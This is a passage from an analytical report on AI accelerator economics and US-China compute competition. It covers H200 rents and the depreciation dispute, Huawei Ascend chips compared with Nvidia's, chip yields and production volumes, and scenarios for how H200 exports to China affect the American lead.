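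If B300s were plentiful, competition would push their rent towards the full cost of owning one, $2.26 in the example above. The H200 would then be worth $0.61 to $1.00 an hour. It would still be worth running, because its running cost is $0.45 an hour. But most of what an H200 earned in late 2026 came from the shortage of newer chips.

SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage mainly to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. It says supply could not keep up partly because memory prices soared and server makers raised their own prices even more. AI companies renewed their H100 contracts, in some cases at the rate they had signed two or three years before. The shortage occurred even though the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

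Rents for Hopper chips such as the H200 were rising in April 2026, so their owners were earning more from them. The gap between B200 and H200 rents widened to $1.80 an hour that month. Tunguz takes this as a sign that older chips lose value when new models need newer designs, but the H200 lost ground only relative to the B200.

### The dispute over depreciation

When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, which is called depreciation. In an example from Rajgopal, a $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported costs over a four-year life, or $5,000 a year over an eight-year life. Assuming a longer life raises reported profits in the early years without changing what the company paid.

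Amazon depreciated its servers over three years until January 2020, when it moved to four (theCUBE Research). The large cloud companies later settled on five or six. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called this kind of accounting "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that because Nvidia releases new products so quickly, the chips' real economic life was two to three years (summarised in The Dig). He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

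Burry had some good evidence. H100 rents had fallen by more than half in two years, and prices for one-year contracts had just reached their lowest point. In early 2025 Amazon had cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, and taken a charge of about $920 million, mostly for equipment it was retiring early. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* argues that new chip designs reduce a chip's value more than wear does, which would make evidence of physical durability largely irrelevant.

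National Law Review reports that Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years because they see them last that long. Meta had lengthened its estimate to five and a half years in the same reporting season that Amazon shortened one of its own. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) doubts that the difference is evidence of manipulation, since under accounting rules each company's estimate depends on how long it expects to use its own equipment. Cooper adds that a company gains little from exaggerating that period, because it must later write off whatever it retires early.

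Market evidence has since gone against Burry's estimate of two to three years. In late 2026 the H100 was four years old and rented for about six times what it cost to run. The A100 was more than six years old and still profitable. In July PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reported another lifespan extension, though "data centre" may refer to buildings as well as servers. But the shortage accounts for much of this, and no Blackwell chip is old enough yet to test a six-year schedule.

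Burry may still be right that current profits look too high. Zeoli estimated the earnings of an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023, in use 70% of the time:

| Year | Cash earned after running costs | Depreciation, equal amounts over six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 |
| 4 to 6, each | about $12,000 | $6,667 |

The chip pays for itself in about a year and a half and earns half its six-year total in the first two years. Depreciating it by the same amount each year therefore deducts too little from profit early on and too much later. These errors would cancel out in a fleet of constant size, but when a company adds chips quickly, most of its chips are young, so it deducts too little overall. Zeoli estimates that depreciation takes 31% of the cash earned by a fleet growing 50% a year, and 40% if the fleet stops growing. By this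 reasoning, six years can be a fair estimate of a chip's life even though the profits reported during a boom are overstated.

Lenders seem to share some of the caution. According to Zeoli, loans secured on AI chips usually must be repaid within three to five years, although CoreWeave's lenders accepted a six-year depreciation schedule.

### Why a chip may last longer in China

The same rule for when to retire a chip applies to Chinese operators, but with different numbers. Export controls keep them from buying Blackwell chips legally, so they can only replace an older chip with a Chinese chip, a smuggled one or rented capacity abroad, which the US rule of November 2026 restricts. Smuggled chips are expensive. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese black-market prices for restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled between January and June 2026.

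If a B300 cost $140,000 instead of $70,000, its full cost in the example would rise from $2.26 to $3.86 an hour. It would then have to do nearly nine times the work of an H200, instead of five times, to make replacement worthwhile. A smuggled chip may also come without a warranty or technical support, which would raise that threshold further.

Electricity supply also gives Chinese operators a reason to keep older chips running. China has added generating capacity much faster than the United States, and its data centres have had less trouble connecting to the grid. Operators with spare power can add new chips without removing old ones, so the argument for replacing H200s in a full American data centre mostly doesn't apply to them.

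Some Chinese data centres may nevertheless retire chips early. Eastmoney's *数据中心，面临折旧“悬崖”？*, a self-published commentary from November 2026, argues that customers no longer choose old GPUs, even though the chips still work. That is plausible for chips with little memory or poor software, but less likely for the H200, which has more memory and bandwidth than most chips a Chinese company can legally buy.

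Chinese owners also depend on Nvidia for software updates and spare parts, and losing either could shorten a chip's life. But American cloud companies have kept some chips in use until seven to nine years after launch. If the H200 lasts as long, one delivered to China in 2026 could stay in use until sometime between 2031 and 2033, well after Hopper chips are no longer used for frontier training.

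## Is a chip that is old in America still ahead of what China can make?

A Chinese company considering an H200 can't get Nvidia's Rubin, so it compares the H200 with the chips it can get. In early December 2026, the H200 had 11% of Rubin's total processing performance (TPP) but about twice the TPP of the Ascend 950, the newest AI chip from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. A chip can therefore be obsolete by American standards and still be better than anything its buyer could get at home. The H200 is clearly better for training, though Huawei's big linked systems may already have overtaken it for serving the largest models.

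### The H200 against Huawei's chips

Huawei's best chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. The Ascend 950 that followed comes in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR is meant for processing prompts, and the 950DT is meant for generating text and for training. The Huawei figures below come from Epoch AI's 2026 study of the company's roadmap and from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

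| Chip | Available from | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | $26,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 12,032 | 128 | 3.2 | $26,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | – |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 | $20,000 |

The H200 has 1.3 times the TPP of the 910C and twice that of either the 950PR or the 950DT. It has three times the memory bandwidth of the 950PR but only 20% more than the 950DT.

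The prices are rough. The H200's is inferred from worldwide sales in late 2025, and the 910C's from Blablová and Rahman's estimate of its performance per dollar. Epoch AI assumed $20,000 for the 950DT because there was no authoritative price. At these prices, an H200 gives about 1.5 times as much TPP per dollar as a 950DT, but 8% less bandwidth per dollar. If Nvidia passed on the full 25% US tariff, an H200 would cost a Chinese buyer $32,500. Its lead in TPP per dollar would shrink to about 20%, and the 950DT would offer 35% more bandwidth per dollar.

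Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has compared the Ascend 950 to the H200, according to *Huawei is now renting out its most advanced GPU clusters* (Amir, 2026). The comparison is fair for the 950DT's memory but not for its processing speed.

Huawei's chips have also fallen short of their specifications in use. McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers concluded the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although its theoretical 16-bit speed is 76% of the H100's. Blablová and Rahman take the 60% to mean 593 trillion operations a second, about 80% of the 910C's theoretical limit. They calculate this from the H100's theoretical speed of 989 trillion, but H100s reached only 700–750 trillion in tests. If DeepSeek compared the speeds both chips actually reached, the 910C ran at 420–450 trillion, less than 60% of its limit.

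Software probably explains part of the shortfall. Developers have complained of bugs, crashes and poor documentation in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) takes a much more favourable view of Huawei's ecosystem, calling it "already mature" and expecting DeepSeek to run mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Its evidence includes the Ascend versions of DeepSeek's low-level software, which DeepSeek released in September 2026. Both views may be right for different customers. DeepSeek has engineers who can write code for one particular chip, while a smaller company needs software that works as delivered. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*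 (2026) reports that Huawei counted 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips in September, which is not many for a platform meant to replace CUDA.

### Why Huawei's newer chip is slower

The 950 has a third less TPP than the 910C it replaces. The 910C cannot do FP8 arithmetic, but with 8-bit integers it should reach about 1,500 trillion operations a second, compared with 1,000 trillion for the 950.

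The main reason is that Huawei used less silicon. The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve its yield, the share of dies that work. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, which made them for a front company before discovering where they were going. For the 950, Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process is less mature.

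Large dies suffer most from a poor process because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across a wafer,

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area).

Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, a die of 665 square millimetres would have a yield of about 18%, and one of 400 square millimetres about 35%. A wafer also has room for 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it would produce 3.3 times as many good ones. Each has only two-thirds of the computing power, so the wafer would provide about 2.2 times as much in total. The 70% is an illustration, and SMIC's real yields are not public, but the calculation shows how Huawei could produce more total computing power by making a slower chip.

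Tests of the 950PR support this explanation. Shan and Patel found many variants of the chip, with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory. They say this is because only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei combines the weaker ones and sells them as lesser models.

Memory was scarce too. Epoch AI believes the 950PR uses something close to the low-power memory found in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Shan and Patel describe it as HBM. Either way, it has half the bandwidth of the 910C's memory. Huawei reduces the effect of this by aiming the 950PR at processing prompts, where bandwidth matters less, and saving its best memory for the 950DT.

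### How long Huawei's chips will trail

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's 950 has half the processing speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

China's chips lag first in transistor density. US and allied controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should raise density by only about 20%, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's lead to stay at roughly two to one through 2030.

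Huawei must therefore get most of its planned improvement from packaging, by using larger dies or more dies per chip. Larger dies lower the yield further. Larger packages have more parts that can fail, and one failure can waste all the good silicon and memory inside. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and its stacked Feynman chip is due in 2028. Huawei doesn't plan to use its own stacking method, LogicFolding, in an Ascend chip before 2030.

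Epoch AI projected that the gap on paper would reach about 17.5 times in 2027. This appears to be Rubin's 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second divided by the 950's 2,000 trillion. Rubin began shipping in August 2026, so the gap is already that wide. When Huang said in April 2025 that China was "right behind us" and "very, very close", the best American chip had three times the 16-bit speed of the 910C, by Blablová and Rahman's count. Huang had a commercial interest in making that claim, because Nvidia was lobbying to sell in China.

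### When will a Chinese chip match the H200?

Fortune (2025) reported that Huawei's original roadmap scheduled the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. McGuire therefore concluded in December 2025 that Huawei would have no chip better than the H200 for two years, and that the 960 would probably not be widely available until 2028.

Huawei has since said, on 17 September 2026, that it will launch a first version, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned (杨, *2026华为全联接大会*, 2026). According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), the 960DT will perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 16,000, 1% more than the H200's. It will also have twice the H200's memory (288 gigabytes) and bandwidth (9.6 TB/s). If Huawei delivers the chip as announced, China will match the H200 on paper in early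 2027, about four and a half years after Nvidia first shipped a chip with the same processing speed.

Real supply can come some time after a chip's launch date. In June 2026, TrendForce (2026) reported a plan to put the 950DT on Huawei's cloud in August, ahead of its fourth-quarter launch date. The first cluster built on the chip began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). A similar delay would put the first large 960DT systems in the middle of 2027.

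The 960DT will also use a lot of scarce memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM is enough for about 240,000 units of the 96-gigabyte 950DT in 2026. The same memory would supply only 80,000 960DTs, which together would have a third less processing power. Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

The new schedule makes Epoch AI's 17.5-fold gap for 2027 less certain. Rubin has 8.8 times the TPP of the 960DT, and the gap would return to 17.5 times only if Rubin Ultra arrives in 2027 with double Rubin's speed. Huawei plans to add the 960PR in the third quarter of 2027, with 8,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and a TPP of 32,000, which would be 80% of the B200's less than three years after the B200 came out. At 8 bits, though, the 960PR would be no faster than the 960DT, and even the Ascend 970, due in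 2028, would have less than three-quarters of the B200's speed. Huawei is therefore catching up mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful for serving models but not yet common in training.

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) took the accelerated roadmap into account and still thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Matching the H200 is a much easier goal because that chip's performance is fixed.

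DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that another Chinese company, Iluvatar CoreX, published results in which its Tiangai 300 beat the H200 on selected metrics. This doesn't establish that the chips are equal, because a company that selects its own metrics can usually find some on which it wins.

A Chinese design passed the H200's TPP years ago. Biren's BR100, announced in 2022, could perform 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a TPP of 16,384, though its memory was only a third as fast as the H200's. Biren depended on TSMC to make the chip, and export restrictions kept it from reaching the market. China has lacked the ability to manufacture such a chip in quantity.

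### How many chips can Huawei make?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap in processing power is wider, with 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. 880,000 H200s would provide as much processing power as all the chips Huawei makes that year.

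Not all of this output is really Chinese. Epoch AI divides it up by the source of the memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | non-HBM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

The 910Cs make up 29% of the units but nearly 40% of the processing power. Huawei cannot keep making them with foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

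After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which is only starting to produce HBM in volume. Epoch AI forecasts that CXMT will raise the capacity it devotes to HBM from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, with Huawei getting 65–75% of the output. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

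The cause of the gap changes over those two years. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as China can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200.

By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to about 9:

11 × 9 ≈ 100.

More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone will not let Huawei match Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could buy in China, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

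Some of the data behind these forecasts is weak. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result speculative. But the gap is so large that an error of a factor of two or three would not change the conclusion. McGuire, working a year earlier from different assumptions, also put Huawei's 2026 output at no more than about 4% of Nvidia's.

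Huawei's own data centres show the same shortage. Its site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 5% as much as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

### Huawei's large systems

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by joining more of them in one scale-up domain. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910C chips, more than five times the 72 in a Blackwell GB300 rack. On paper, that gives it about 1.6 times the rack's 16-bit speed and nearly two and a half times its memory. Each 910C can send 400 GB/s to the others, almost as much as an H200 can send within its eight-chip server.

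Huawei has designed a system for the 950 with up to 8,192 chips, which Epoch AI considers less impressive than it sounds. In a Blackwell rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei's system has 64 chips per rack, 16 racks per pod and eight pods, and traffic between distant chips has to share links. The company advertises how fast each chip can send data into this network, but doesn't publish how fast the data can cross it.

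AsiaOne reports that by September 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems, of all generations, to over 370 customers.

These systems could matter a great deal for serving large mixture-of-experts models, where the H200 is weak. On DeepSeek R1, a GB300 in a rack produced 12 to 19 times as many tokens as an H200. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a GB300 produces only about three times as many as a 950DT. If both ratios held for the same model, a 950DT in a large system would produce roughly four to six times as many tokens as an H200.

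That is probably too favorable to the 950DT. Cunningham calculated the Ascend figures from a model of the system instead of measuring them, and used newer AI models than R1. But even if the GB300 were ten times as productive as the 950DT, the 950DT would still be slightly ahead of the H200 on this kind of work. For smaller models that fit in one server, Huawei's larger domain helps much less, and the H200's faster processing and memory should keep it ahead.

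Chinese AI companies have made stronger claims. In early December MiniMax said its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens a second per chip on the 950DT, matching rival models on the GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). This compares different models as well as different chips, and a model that needs less arithmetic per token will run faster on any hardware. MiniMax also designed M4 to save HBM by moving part of its working data to solid-state drives. The result shows that a model built around the 950DT's limits can run well on it, but not that the chip equals a GB300.

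DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a more modest estimate. In a leaked discussion with investors in July 2026, he reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham considers that four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but not for training.

### Training on Chinese chips

Training depends more on processing speed, and Cunningham puts the GB300 at eight to ten times the 910C or 950DT for this work. The GB300 has 2.5 times the H200's 8-bit speed, so an H200 would match roughly three to four 950DTs in training, compared with two based on their specifications. The difference comes from time that Huawei's clusters lose to slow communication, failures and restarts.

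Chinese companies long avoided the problem by training on American chips. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, appeared only in January 2024.

The best evidence that this has changed comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. In 2026 it disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses about 48 billion weights for each token and learned from 35 trillion tokens. With the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the training took

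6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations.

Meituan did not name the chips but said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham concludes that they were probably Huawei's older 910B or something similar. If they ran at 30% of their theoretical speed and lost some time to failures, the job would have taken about 33 days. About 19,000 H200s running at the same efficiency could have done it in the same time.

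Meituan's account is plausible, and it shows that Chinese chips can train a very large model. It leaves out how long the run took and how much of the chips' capacity was wasted, so outsiders can't tell what the run cost. LongCat also performs below the leading models.

The case of DeepSeek V4 is less clear. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the model's training, but neither company has said which stage. Some later stages, such as having the model generate and score many possible answers, resemble inference and suit Huawei's chips much better than the initial training run does.

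Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could complete the main training run of a model the size of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in about five days. A Chinese company with enough 950DTs and enough time could therefore train such a model without American chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

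## Can large numbers of older chips make up for the lag?

A Chinese company that can buy only Hopper chips can still match an American cluster of Blackwell chips on paper if it gets enough of them. In general,

total computing power = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of their theoretical speed that the chips reach on a real job. It usually falls as more chips work on the same job.

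The total also depends on whether the chips are compared by processing speed or memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s. Those chips equal only 224,000 H100s in 8-bit processing speed, but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth.

### Matching 100,000 B300s

Khan and colleagues list the speed and maximum power draw of eight-chip servers. From their figures, one can work out how many H200s would match 100,000 B300s if both fleets had the same utilisation:

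| Fleet | Chips | Servers | Maximum server power |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300s | 100,000 | 12,500 | 189 MW |
| H200s matching their 8-bit speed | 225,000 | 28,125 | 287 MW |
| H200s matching their 4-bit speed | 675,000 | 84,375 | 861 MW |

The power figures exclude cooling and the network between servers. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 98 megawatts in the 8-bit case would cost about $86 million a year, far less than the roughly $6 billion the chips would cost at Nvidia's reported asking price of $27,000 each for Chinese buyers. The 4-bit fleet needs 861 megawatts, more than four times the B300s' power, and that much is hard to find at one site even where electricity is plentiful. It also needs nearly seven times as many servers and proportionally more floor space.

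The 225,000 H200s would have 35% more total memory bandwidth than the B300s. A company could also buy fewer H200s and train for longer. A training run that takes 90 days on the B300s would take about 200 days on 100,000 H200s.

### Where adding chips stops helping

Large clusters usually connect their servers through layers of switches. In the standard design, three layers of *k*-port switches can connect at most *k*³/4 chips at full speed. With 128-port switches, the maximum is 524,288 chips, enough for the 225,000 H200s but not for the 675,000. The larger fleet would need a fourth layer, which adds cost and delay.

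Failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. If faulty chips and memory caused as many interruptions per chip as in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a single job on 100,000 chips would stop about once an hour, one on 225,000 chips every 26 minutes, and one on 675,000 every nine minutes. If each stop lasted five minutes, the three jobs would lose 9%, 19% and 58% of their time. These figures probably overstate the H200's disadvantage, because a B300 has more silicon and memory that can fail, and engineers can design a job to continue without the broken servers. When a fleet serves users, a failure affects only the requests on one server or a small group of servers.

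Model size is a harder limit to overcome by adding chips. An eight-chip H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion 8-bit weights but little more. A 72-chip GB300 rack has about 20,000 gigabytes. Buying more H200 servers lets an operator run more copies of a model, but a larger model still has to be split across servers connected by a slow network. At the 12-fold to 19-fold advantage that SemiAnalysis measured for racks, replacing 100,000 GB300s for serving DeepSeek R1 would take 1.2 to 1.9 million H200s.

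### Estimates of the US lead

The same arithmetic applies to countries. Before the H200 decision, Khan and colleagues estimated what shares of the AI computing power produced in 2026 would go to the United States and China.

They counted in B300s. American companies were expected to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million, of which three-quarters would stay in the United States and the rest go to partner countries. China's own output came to about 250,000 by 8-bit speed. With no exports and no smuggling, the US lead would be

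(6.89 million × 0.75) ÷ 250,000 ≈ 21.

If AI companies made full use of 4-bit arithmetic, about 70% of the American capacity would count three times over and the lead would be 49. Unrestricted H200 sales would shrink it sharply:

| Case | US lead at 8 bits | US lead with full use of 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, lowest Chinese demand | 4.0 | 6.7 |
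| Unrestricted H200 sales, highest Chinese demand | 1.3 | 2.1 |

In their summary, Khan and colleagues merge the two columns into one range, from 6.7 down to 1.2, but their main text gives the low end as 1.3. They also write in the main text that the range of 4.0 to 1.3 assumes 4-bit use, which must be a mistake because 4-bit use widens the American lead.

The demand assumptions come from the Institute for Progress report on the B30A. In the lowest case, China spends enough to buy 26% of Nvidia's planned output, which matches the share of its revenue that Nvidia earned in China before the 2022 controls. In the highest case, it spends enough to buy 45% of the output of all American chip designers, and manufacturers cannot expand to make up the difference. Khan and colleagues assumed the same spending for the H200 but only 70% as much computing power, because H200 clusters cost more for the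 same performance. They also assumed that Beijing would contribute up to $15 billion in subsidies, too little to close that cost gap.

The lowest case can be checked by hand. Nvidia accounts for 63% of American output, so China's purchases come to

6.89 million × 0.63 × 0.26 × 0.7 ≈ 790,000 B300-equivalents,

or about 2 million H200s. Adding China's own 250,000 and about 280,000 smuggled B300-equivalents gives a US lead of 3.9, close to the published 4.0.

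The fall from 21 to 4 overstates the effect of H200 sales, because Khan and colleagues included smuggling in the cases with those sales but not in the headline case without exports. With the same smuggling and no exports, their assumptions give a lead of about 10 at 8 bits. So in the lowest-demand case, the H200 sales themselves cut the lead from about 10 to 4.

### Forecast sales and actual sales

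Two million H200s at $27,000 each would have cost about $54 billion. Sales on that scale seemed plausible in December 2025, when TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put unconstrained Chinese demand at $40–50 billion.

Actual sales were far smaller. The first deliveries made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue (The Next Web 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). In the following quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China and then stopped shipping (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Those sales were about 2.1% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter (黃 2026, *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*), less than a tenth of the 26% in the lowest-demand case. Sales over the two quarters totalled at most $3.3 billion, enough for about 120,000 H200s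 at the reported price.

H200 sales were low under a restrictive policy, so exports had reduced the American lead only slightly by December 2026. This doesn't refute the scenarios, which estimated the effects of unrestricted sales.

### What three million H200s would have done

McGuire considered a larger quantity, three million H200s in 2026 and another 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 chips alone would have given China more computing power than it could otherwise produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make a million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s. Those chips would have the total processing performance (TPP) of about 630,000 H200s, so that year's imports would have provided nearly five times as much as Huawei. With Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei, 880,000 H100-equivalents, the ratio falls to 3.4.

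McGuire also considered an equal split of the chips among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Each would have received 750,000, enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating. American companies have since built much bigger ones. By late November 2026, a site with 750,000 H200s would have had about half the computing power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and ranked just outside the world's top five.

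Three million was never possible under the rule that BIS issued a month later, which limits exports of each chip to half of its American sales. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), a later report from the Institute for Progress, estimated the allowance from about 2.1 million H200s sold worldwide, three-quarters of them in the United States:

2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 790,000.

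IFP put the ceiling at about a million chips, allowing for higher American sales than the data showed and for AMD's MI325X. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), used a cap of 890,000 and concluded that this many H200s would raise China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline.

That percentage depends heavily on how much computing power China would otherwise have had. If the 890,000 H200s add 250%, the baseline is only about 360,000 H100-equivalents, well under half of what Epoch AI now expects Huawei alone to produce in 2026. With Epoch AI's figure as the baseline, the same imports would roughly double the year's supply. IFP's claim that a million chips would be about four times China's domestic output has the same weakness.

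China's existing stock gives another sense of scale. ChinaTalk estimated it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents before any licensed H200s arrived, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |

A separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, also came to about 2.8 million. Three million H200s would have doubled this stock, and one million would have added about a third. The roughly 120,000 that China could have bought with its actual spending would have added about 4%.

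This stock is spread over many companies and sites, so nobody could use all of it for one training run. The rented part is the least certain, and the US rule of November 2026 may reduce it.

### Do H200s for China take chips from American buyers?

Exports can also narrow the American lead by leaving fewer chips for American customers. This depends first on whether Nvidia has already made the H200s it exports. Exporting a chip from a warehouse uses no new factory capacity, and IFP found only weak evidence that American buyers wanted the existing stock at the current price. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Its combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

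New production is different, because an H200 and a B200 use the same memory part, an eight-layer stack of HBM3e. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 eight. If suppliers cannot make any more stacks, 100,000 H200s use up the memory for

100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s.

At 8-bit precision, those B200s would have had 1.7 times the total speed of the H200s, so the United States would lose more computing power than China gained. IFP calls this the maximum trade-off because the estimate assumes that memory supply cannot grow.

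The ratio also depends on which part is in shortest supply. An H200 has one processor die and a B200 has two of roughly the same size. If factories ran short of processor wafers instead of memory, 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s, and the American loss would be only 14% larger than the Chinese gain.

In CSIS's *Export Controls*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues that H200 exports do not deprive American customers of frontier chips. Howell sees "no practical way" to shift production between the H200 and Rubin, because Rubin uses a newer 3-nanometre process, a different type of packaging and the next generation of memory, HBM4. Howell also argues that the government should not direct a private company's production, and that the 25% tariff already gives Nvidia a reason to serve American customers first.

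Howell is right about the short term, because Nvidia cannot put a finished stack of HBM3e into a Rubin chip or turn a half-made Hopper wafer into a Rubin one. But Howell's article doesn't discuss Blackwell, which shares far more with the H200, and Howell assumes that separate parts must come from separate factories. TSMC's advanced processes share 85–90% of their tools, according to IFP, and TSMC has been converting older lines to 3 nanometres. SK Hynix and Micron, which together have nearly 80% of the HBM market, make the memory chips for HBM3e and HBM4 on the same processes. Over several months, steady H200 production could therefore slow Rubin production as well.

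Nvidia's behaviour in March 2026 supports this. It had reportedly made about 250,000 new H200s when it paused production to wait for Chinese import approval and moved the capacity to Rubin. Howell could answer that Nvidia was putting American customers first without government orders. That may be true, but the move is hard to reconcile with the claim that production cannot shift.

IFP's figure of 75,000 B200s applies if Nvidia is still making B200s in quantity and eight-layer HBM3e is the scarcest part. Those conditions became less likely during 2026. The B300 uses 12-layer stacks, and by August Nvidia had Rubin in full production (NVIDIA 2026). As B200 production winds down, fewer American orders need the same memory part as the H200. The H200 then competes with newer chips mainly for shared equipment, and the effect on American orders is slower and harder to measure.

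The number of B200s that American customers could have lost so far is small. If all 250,000 new H200s had displaced B200s at IFP's maximum rate, American customers would have lost about 190,000 B200s, or about 2% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. At a million newly made H200s a year, the loss would be four times as large.

### Goals that depend on the total, and goals that depend on the chip

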